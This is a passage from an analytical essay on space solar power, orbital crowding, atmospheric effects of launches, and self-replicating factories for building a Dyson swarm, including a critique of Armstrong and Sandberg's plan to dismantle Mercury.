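where D₁ and D₂ are the widths of the transmitter and receiver, λ is the wavelength and d is the distance. For microwaves of 5.2 cm from geostationary orbit, a transmitter 1 km wide needs a receiver about 4.6 km wide. Most designs also lose around half of the electricity while converting it to microwaves, sending it and converting it back. This doubles the mass needed for each kilowatt that reaches the grid.

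Lasers need much smaller equipment. From 500 km up, a half-metre mirror can put most of an infrared beam onto a receiver 2.4 metres wide. The start-up Cowboy Space launched a satellite in October 2026 to test this, according to Newcomer's *The New Space Race*. But clouds block lasers, and a powerful beam would be dangerous to anything that crossed it.

Starship has reached orbit since NASA's study, making it more believable that launch costs could fall below the roughly $1,000 per kilogram the study assumed. NASA estimated that much cheaper launch and several other improvements would bring the cost of power from its designs down to between 3 and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Solar panels and batteries on the ground have also become cheaper. More importantly, most companies no longer want to send the power to Earth. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025)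 argues that sending data to and from orbit takes far less energy than beaming down the power to process it. Computing can use power in orbit, but steel and cement factories still need it on the ground.

### Crowded orbits

About 17,000 satellites are now in orbit. Starlink satellites already maneuver to avoid other objects more than 300,000 times a year, or 35 to 40 times per satellite. If satellites moved at random, the number of close approaches each one made would rise in proportion to the number of other satellites. With a million satellites instead of 11,000, each would have to maneuver almost ten times a day. One company can arrange its satellites so that they rarely come close to each other, but this depends on the satellites continuing to work and on other operators sharing their plans.

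Forethought considers debris a modest threat, since debris has caused no confirmed Starlink failures in about 27,000 satellite-years. That record is compatible with a failure rate as high as one per 9,000 satellite-years, which would disable more than 100 satellites a year in a fleet of a million. Starmind's panels would be several times larger than those of most current Starlinks, so debris would hit them more often. Air drag removes dead satellites within years below about 600 km, but higher up they can stay for decades, and collisions there could create fragments that cause further collisions.

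SpaceX's licence covers altitudes up to 1,002 km, but the company must submit a final debris plan before launching anything above 600 km, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). The US Government Accountability Office warned in April 2026 that crowding could endanger crewed missions.

The orbits with constant sunlight would eventually fill up. At 250 watts per square metre, generating one terawatt takes 4,000 square kilometres of panels. These would form a ribbon 90 metres wide if they were laid in a single ring around the Earth at an altitude of 600 km. Matching present world energy use would take a ribbon nearly 2 km wide, though the panels could be divided among satellites at several altitudes. Generating a thousand times as much would take a ribbon 1,800 km wide, so most of the collectors would have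 to go much farther from Earth.

### Metal, soot and water in the upper atmosphere

Satellites in low orbit burn up when they fall, leaving fine particles of aluminium oxide. Van Berkel reports that when US government scientists simulated 10,000 tonnes of satellites burning up each year, the particles changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by 1.5 °C and weakened the spring ozone hole. A full Starmind fleet would drop 800,000 tonnes a year, 80 times as much, and a terawatt of satellites at Musk's specific mass would drop 2 million. Nobody knows how those amounts would affect the atmosphere. Owners could avoid much of this pollution by recycling old satellites in orbit, but no company can do that yet.

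Exhaust also matters because soot and water stay in the dry stratosphere for years, while rain soon washes soot out of the air below. In another US government simulation, from 2022, 10,000 tonnes of rocket soot a year warmed parts of the stratosphere by up to about 2 °C. Starship's methane burns more cleanly than Falcon 9's kerosene, but measurements are scarce. If each kilogram of methane produced one gram of soot, 100,000 launches would emit about 98,000 tonnes, perhaps half of it in the stratosphere or above.

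Those launches would also release some 220 million tonnes of water vapour. In 2022 a very unusual eruption of the Hunga Tonga volcano put about 150 million tonnes into the stratosphere, increasing the water content there by around a tenth. Launching a terawatt of satellites in one year would thus have a similar effect, and replacing them every five years would add about a fifth as much vapour each year.

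Launching one terawatt from Earth therefore looks possible, though it would do significant damage to the upper atmosphere, which engineers might reduce. Earth launches could not plausibly supply enough collectors to raise energy use a thousandfold, to 20 PW. Even at 10 kg per kilowatt, the collectors would weigh 200 billion tonnes, about twice the mass of all the material people now extract in a year. They would take 2 billion launches, whose propellant would contain as much energy as the world now uses in 175 years. Structures of that size would have to come from factories on the Moon or elsewhere in space, where moving material takes far less energy.

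## Building large structures from material in space

A kilogram of rock needs just under 3 MJ of energy to escape from the Moon and about 9 MJ to escape from Mercury. Starship burns propellant containing about 520 MJ to put a kilogram into low Earth orbit. The Moon and Mercury also have almost no atmosphere, so a mass driver (a long track that accelerates cargo with magnets) could launch material without rockets. The difficulty is getting enough machinery there to mine and refine the material, so plans for very large structures rely on factories that copy themselves.

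### Seeds, closure and imported parts

The factory's seed is the first equipment to arrive. The seed's mass determines how many rockets it takes to start, and its replication time determines how fast the factory can grow. Closure is the share of its own parts, by mass, that the factory can make from local material, and the rest has to come from Earth.

How hard it is for a machine to copy itself depends on what its surroundings provide. Von Neumann imagined a robot in a sea of spare parts that followed instructions on a tape to build a copy of itself, then copied the tape into the new robot. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) points out that the problem can become trivial if the parts are complicated enough, for example if the robot only has to fit a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. On the Moon there is only soil, so a factory would have to make metals first,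 then parts, then machines.

As a factory grows, even a small gap in closure requires large shipments from Earth. An industry that grows to mass M with closure c needs about (1 − c)M from Earth. The table applies this formula to a 100-tonne seed after ten doublings, and to the 200 billion tonnes of collectors needed for a thousandfold rise in energy use, assuming 10 kg per kilowatt.

| Closure | Imports for 100,000 tonnes | Imports for 200 billion tonnes |
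|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 tonnes | 20 billion tonnes |
| 96% | 4,000 tonnes | 8 billion tonnes |
| 99.9% | 100 tonnes | 200 million tonnes |
| 99.9999% | 100 kg | 200,000 tonnes |

Rockets carried about 3,200 tonnes to orbit in 2025, so 96% closure might be enough for a lunar base but not for anything on the scale of a Dyson swarm. If Earth could send only a fixed mass each year, the industry's growth would also stop being exponential. At 96% closure, 4,000 tonnes of imports a year would allow it to add at most 100,000 tonnes a year.

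Chips are the most obvious import, because they are light and very hard to make. An EUV machine, which prints the finest circuits, weighs about 180 tonnes, more than the whole seed in NASA's design. But an eight-chip server, which Binder estimates could replace about 130 people, weighs about 130 kg. A lunar industry could import about a kilogram of computing for each worker it needed and make the heavy parts itself. That would work for the first ten or twenty doublings, and by then the industry might be able to build its own chip plants.

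### NASA's lunar factory

The best-known design is a factory that would start from a 100-tonne seed on the Moon and copy itself every year. One team designed it during a ten-week summer study in 1980. Eighteen educators and fifteen NASA engineers took part in the study (Freitas 1981, *Report On The NASA/ASEE 1980 Summer Study On Advanced Automation*).

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes how a self-expanding lunar factory would work. Robots would first melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to pave a circular floor. Other robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry it inside, where chemical plants would separate the minerals and extract metals with hydrofluoric acid. Casting machines and lasers would turn the metals and molten basalt into parts, and assembly robots would build the parts into new machines. The initial factory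 would be 120 metres across and take a year to set up. A roof of solar cells would cover the whole site and supply 1.7 megawatts at first, rising to about 2 gigawatts after the factory had expanded a thousandfold over ten years.

Earlier studies had assumed closure of 90% to 96%, but NASA's team aimed for 100%. It listed the chemical elements the machines would need and redesigned the machines to avoid the rarer elements. The seed included a 7-tonne chip plant that used 20 kilowatts. Engineers on Earth could still send instructions, so the factory needed full closure for materials, parts and energy but not for information. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a stricter standard and calls near-complete closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue.

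The team argued that closure was plausible but did not prove it, which would have required listing every part, down to the washers, and showing that the factory could make enough of each within a year. It chose a seed mass of 100 tonnes because NASA's rockets might be able to deliver that much and because earlier proposals had used similar figures. It assumed a copying time of one year for similar reasons, and derived neither number from a parts list. The study is therefore good evidence that nothing obvious rules out a lunar factory, but weak evidence that one could copy itself in a year.

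*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* illustrates the appeal of self-replicating factories with the example of a 100-tonne lunar plant. If the plant could not copy itself, it would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells, enough for 500 GW. If the number of plants could double every year, there would be about 4,000 after twelve years, and together they would make the cells in another eighteen months.

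But a seed starts out much smaller than industry on Earth. Going from 1.7 megawatts to present world energy use takes between 23 and 24 doublings, and reaching a thousand times present use takes ten more. Suppose a seed started working on the Moon on the day that industry on Earth began to double every year. Six years later, when waste heat on Earth was becoming a serious problem, the lunar factory would supply only about 100 megawatts. Sending a larger seed, of 100,000 tonnes, would save ten doublings, but that is more than thirty times the mass that rockets took to orbit in 2025.

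### A probe that takes a thousand years

The same engineer, Freitas, had already designed a slower machine. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas 1980) describes a starship that would land a 443-tonne seed on a moon of a Jupiter-like planet. Over 500 years the seed would grow into a 346,000-tonne factory, which would then build a new starship every 500 years. The first copy would therefore be finished about 1,000 years after the seed landed.

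The seed's mass would double every 52 years. This slow growth is partly an assumption, because Freitas chose the 500-year periods first and then worked out how big the factory had to be. Growth is also slow because many of the starship's alloys, which he took from an earlier starship design, need a lot of molybdenum. Molybdenum makes up less than two parts per million of the rock he assumed, so supplying it accounts for two-thirds of the 3,860 kg of ore that the factory must process every second. Freitas also adds up the ore needed for each element separately, though one load of rock could supply several. NASA's team avoided much of this digging by designing its machines around common elements.

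Later proposals don't require the system to make all of its own parts from the start. In 2013 Philip Metzger and colleagues suggested sending crude machines to the Moon and having each generation make a larger share of the next. In their model, landing 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years produces a self-sufficient industry of 156 tonnes. Landing 41 tonnes produces an industry of up to 40,000 tonnes, which is roughly a thousandfold expansion, or a doubling every two years.

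*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) describes a factory that people control and that imports its most complicated parts. Operators on Earth would run a factory on the Moon by remote control, but one on Mercury or in the asteroid belt would need astronauts, partly because radio signals take minutes to get there. AGI would remove the need for astronauts, so no one would have to transport and house a crew that grows with the factory.

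Shubov also collected data on how long metalworking machines take to produce their own weight. A pipe mill takes about two days, and he estimates 12 to 20 days for the several machines that most metal must pass through. Shaping metal would therefore limit growth much less than making the electronics and the power supply. He puts a Dyson swarm about 50 doublings away, though his stages add up to between 55 and 63. At one doubling a year, that would take 50 years or more after the ten years he allows for setting up.

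### A swarm built from Mars

A Dyson swarm consists of separate collectors because a solid shell around the Sun would not hold together or stay in place. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) proposes a small swarm orbiting Mars that would supply Earth with 18.5 TW, about what the world used in 2019. The swarm would need 5.5 billion satellites, each a folding metal mirror 20 metres across. The mirrors would reflect sunlight to power stations on the Martian surface, which would beam the energy to receivers orbiting the Earth. At most 2.8% of the sunlight that hit the mirrors would reach users as electricity.

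Robots would make the 290 kg satellites on Mars, and a mass driver would launch one every five seconds. A single mass driver would need about 870 years to launch them all, so Smith assumes the robots build another each year. The swarm would then be complete after 47 years if 90% of its energy goes into expansion, or after 83 years if half does. Setting up the first factories would add about four years.

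Most of that time follows from how long a satellite takes to supply as much energy as was used to build it. Smith guesses that each takes a trillion joules to build, including its share of new robots and factories. By his figures, a satellite's mirror provides about 18 kilowatts of electricity on Mars, so it takes 1.8 years to supply that much energy. The swarm can double every 15 months at best, and it takes more than 32 doublings to get from one satellite to 5.5 billion. Starting with a thousand satellites would save about 13 years. Smith calls the trillion joules his least accurate input. It comes to about 3,400 MJ per kilogram, 45 times the energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminium.

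The design also has some mistakes. Smith puts Mars 1.88 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but the true figure is 1.52 (a Martian year lasts 1.88 Earth years). This understates the sunlight there by about a third. On the other hand, he doesn't count the half of each orbit that the mirrors spend in the planet's shadow. Correcting both would raise the number of satellites to about 7 billion. More seriously, he puts the satellites only 55 km above the surface, where the atmosphere would bring down large thin mirrors within minutes. NASA's Mars orbiters have used the atmosphere to slow down at about 100 km. A higher orbit would solve this, but each power station would need a wider field of mirrors to catch the light.

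Smith chose Mars over Mercury because Mars is cooler and easier to reach. The most ambitious plan takes advantage of Mercury's sunlight, which is more than fifteen times as intense as sunlight on Mars.

### Dismantling Mercury

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) examined whether humanity could send probes to every galaxy within reach. The probes would need the Sun's whole output for a few hours. To capture it, Armstrong and Sandberg proposed taking Mercury apart and using half of it to make collectors around the Sun. That much material would cover a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, with an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres, at 3.9 kg per square metre, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

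Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Robots use the power to mine rock and launch it into space, where factories make it into collectors. The collectors send their power back to Mercury, so the next batch of rock is much larger. They assume that

- a third of the sunlight reaches the machines as useful energy;
- a tenth of that energy lifts rock off the planet, at 9 MJ per kilogram, and the rest goes into processing or is lost;
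- half of the rock is suitable for collectors;
- turning rock into working collectors takes five years.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of solar collectors would supply about 3 GW. A tenth of that power would lift 33 kg of rock off the planet each second, or more than 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that rock would make about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Each five-year batch would therefore be hundreds of times larger than the one before, and six or seven batches would be enough to use up the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of it removed in the last four years.

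Five years is the delay before new collectors start work, not the time the swarm takes to double. The lag equation used earlier for factories on Earth also describes the swarm:

dA/dt = 135 A(t − L)

Here A is the area of collectors, t is time in years and L is the delay. The factor of 135 a year follows from the assumptions above. With a delay of five years, the swarm eventually doubles every eight or nine months. This simple version gives 36 years to dismantle all of Mercury instead of 31, partly because it ignores that the planet's gravity weakens as it shrinks. The table shows the results for other delays.

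| Delay before collectors start work | Eventual doubling time | Time to remove all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 months | 63 years |
| 5 years | 8 months | 36 years |
| 2 years | 4 months | 17 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 6 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | 1.7 years |

Errors in the other inputs matter less. If each square kilometre of collectors produced new ones at half the assumed rate, the job would take 41 years, and at a tenth of the rate it would take 59. Starting with a seed a thousand times larger would save only about seven years. Armstrong and Sandberg are right that the details hardly matter as long as the collectors can power the production of more collectors.

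However, they don't count the machinery. Freitas's probe study cites an aluminium refinery design that weighs 4,750 tonnes and handles 31 kg of soil a second, about as much as power from the first square kilometre of panels could lift. The seed would therefore need some 5,000 tonnes of refinery as well as the panels. Five years later, the project would need 670 times as much refinery, which would weigh more than the new collectors. Making the machinery would roughly double the material needed and slow growth proportionally. That would add only a few years if robots can build refineries and mass drivers within the five-year cycle. But Mercury would need a complete industry that can copy itself, including its chips, and not just a mine and a collector factory.

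At first, the iron would also be hard to get. Mercury is about 70% metal, but nearly all of its iron is in the core. The surface is only about 1% iron, according to Smith, and about 7% aluminium and 10% magnesium. Early collectors would probably be made of those lighter metals.

### Why Mercury would overheat

Towards the end of the plan to disassemble Mercury, a large share of the Sun's power would go to the planet. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, calculated that if all of the Sun's power went there and turned into heat, the planet's surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, compared with less than 6,000 kelvin for the Sun's surface.

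The temperature that the machinery can survive limits how much heat Mercury can shed. Lifting the whole planet against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ J. Suppose that each joule of lifting produces one joule of waste heat on the surface. If E is the energy needed for lifting, S is Mercury's surface area and T is its surface temperature, the radiation formula used earlier for satellites gives a minimum time of

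t = E/(σST⁴)

| Surface temperature | All of Mercury | Outermost 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,600 years | 226 years |
| 2,000 K | 850 years | 14 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 3 years |
| 4,000 K | 53 years | 11 months |

Iron and silicate rock melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K. Tantalum hafnium carbide, one of the most heat-resistant solids known, melts at around 4,000 K. Even in the 850-year row, the mass drivers would therefore be working on molten ground. Electronics and magnets would need far cooler surroundings, or refrigerators, which would give off heat too.

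Assuming only one joule of waste heat for each joule of lifting is also optimistic. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan uses nine times as much energy for processing and losses as for lifting. If all of that became heat on Mercury, the estimate would rise from 850 years to about 7,700. To avoid that, builders would have to launch raw rock and refine it in orbit, where they could spread out the radiators.

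Storing the heat inside the planet would not help for long. At the Sun's full power output, Mercury's average temperature would rise by about two degrees a second, and heat spreads far too slowly through rock. A more promising idea in thequantummilkman's post is to throw rock a few hundred metres up, where a heavy scoop in orbit would catch it. The collision would heat the scoop, which could then cool down in space. Nobody has worked out how large the scoops would need to be or how quickly they could return.

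So the 31-year figure for the whole planet is almost certainly wrong, but the swarm would be enormous before heat became a problem. At 2,000 K, Mercury could shed about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts. If lifting material produced that much heat and used a tenth of the swarm's power, the swarm would be supplying over 30 million times as much energy as the world uses now. Heat therefore wouldn't stop the swarm from reaching a thousand times present use, which takes about 17 years in the simple model with a five-year delay, or 17 exawatts (the "Dyson sphere" of the earlier bet), which takes about 24 years.

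The smaller target, a thousandfold rise to 20 PW, might not require launching anything. Mercury intercepts about 170 PW of sunlight, almost the same as the Earth, because its closeness to the Sun makes up for its smaller size. (The figure of 6.5 PW in thequantummilkman's post is too low.) At Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency of a third, panels covering the surface would supply nearly three times the power needed. The industry using that power would have to be on Mercury too, or the power would have to be sent elsewhere.

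### Lighter collectors and the asteroids

Lighter collectors would greatly reduce the heat problem for a full swarm because builders could take less material from the planet. If they remove only a small fraction α, starting from the outside, they need about (5/3)α of the energy required to take apart the whole planet. Removing 1% of Mercury therefore takes about 1.7% of the energy, which is why the times in the table's second column are so much shorter. If half of that rock were usable, the collectors could weigh 39 grams per square metre, less than half as much as Binder's plastic film for use on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg had already suggested metal film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame. An iron film of that thickness would weigh about 8 grams per square metre, not counting the frame.

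Sandberg has since written, in reply to a critic, that he now prefers statites, very light foil collectors that hover because the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity. He wrote that he would need material from only the biggest asteroids, and not from Mercury. A perfect mirror would hover at any distance from the Sun if it weighed about 1.5 grams per square metre. A complete sphere of such mirrors at Mercury's distance would weigh about 6 × 10¹⁹ kg, or about 7% of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Each collector's reflector, frame, controls and generator could together weigh no more than a sheet of aluminium just over half a micrometre thick, and no spacecraft has come close to being that light for its area.

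The critic had argued that the Mercury plan violated the second law of thermodynamics, since no arrangement of mirrors can make a target hotter than the surface of the Sun. That limit does apply to focused sunlight, but Sandberg answered that he and Armstrong had meant to convert the light first into electricity or microwaves, which can be concentrated further, with some losses.

Asteroids are much easier to take apart than planets. At a given density, the energy that holds a body together grows with the fifth power of its radius, but its surface area grows only with the square. The time needed to shed the heat of lifting is therefore proportional to the cube of the radius. For a body with a hundredth of Mercury's radius, Mercury's 850 years at 2,000 K would shrink to about seven and a half hours. At room temperature, it would take less than two years. Refining, however, takes about as much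 energy per kilogram on an asteroid as on a planet. As on a planet, builders would have to spread the rock out before processing it.

The asteroid belt contains about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg, less than 1% of Mercury's mass. Half of it would provide only 28 grams per square metre for a complete sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Sunlight in the belt is also about fifty times weaker than at Mercury, so a swarm there with Armstrong and Sandberg's heavy collectors and five-year delay would double about every 20 months, compared with eight or nine at Mercury. With collectors of 39 grams per square metre, it would double about every seven months. Thin collectors would therefore make up for the weak sunlight, and builders could also send finished ones closer to the Sun.

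Sandberg thought that heat might slow mining that was too concentrated, and gave that as another reason to work at many places in the belt. But he worried more about deciding how many of each machine to build at each moment. Binder's planner solves the same problem for American industries using input-output tables. Nobody has comparable tables for an industry on Mercury or Ceres, so nobody can yet say whether it would double in months or decades.

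### From a possible design to a date

All of these plans are exploratory engineering. Armstrong and Sandberg write that showing a machine to be compatible with known physics is the easy part, and that estimating when, how or whether anyone could build it is much more subtle. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does and automate any task that people can perform, so they expect AI and self-copying machines within "the next few millennia". Their 31 years begin only after such machines exist.

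Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* defends the method with two examples, Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets and Arthur C. Clarke's proposal to relay radio and telephone signals around the world through three satellites above the equator. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also ruled out gunpowder, because its exhaust is too slow to get a rocket into space. Clarke made his proposal about 19 years before the first such satellite was launched.

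Besides being picked with hindsight, both examples were unusually easy to check. A single equation shows whether a rocket can reach orbital speed, and simple geometry shows how much of the Earth three satellites can cover. No such test exists for a factory with thousands of different parts, where one missing material can stop everything else. The heat problem on Mercury took only a short calculation to find, but it shows how easily a plan can leave out something important.

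Other cases make dates look much less predictable. Cyrano de Bergerac described a trip to the Moon by multi-stage rocket in the 1650s, three centuries before anyone made such a trip. Shubov reports that experts in the 1970s expected launches to cost $400 to $600 per kilogram by the 1980s, in 2018 dollars, but the average stayed at about $18,500 until around 2010. The rockets they expected were physically possible, but nobody built them. According to *Advanced automation for space missions*, NASA's lunar study was meant to identify what would make its missions feasible by the end of the 20th century, and Freitas wrote that it looked 25 to 50 years ahead. Forty-six years after the study, nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw material, even on Earth.

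AGI could change this, because all of these projects lacked engineers and money. Epoch AI proposes that researchers estimate the effect by defining one technology precisely, assuming a number of AI workers with specified abilities, and working out how long they would take to develop it. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could do it within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. Otherwise, researchers would at least learn what prevented it.

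Shubov thinks that designing the part of a space factory that shapes metal and assembles machines might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years of theory and experiment. A million AI experts could do that much work within months, but the experiments would still take time. Engineers could test most of the machinery in vacuum chambers on Earth. They would probably test the rest on the Moon, which is three days away, before going to Mercury. The BepiColombo probe needed more than seven years and nine planetary flybys to reach Mercury. Faster spacecraft could shorten the trip, but a seed factory that failed there for lack of one part might still wait months or years for a replacement.
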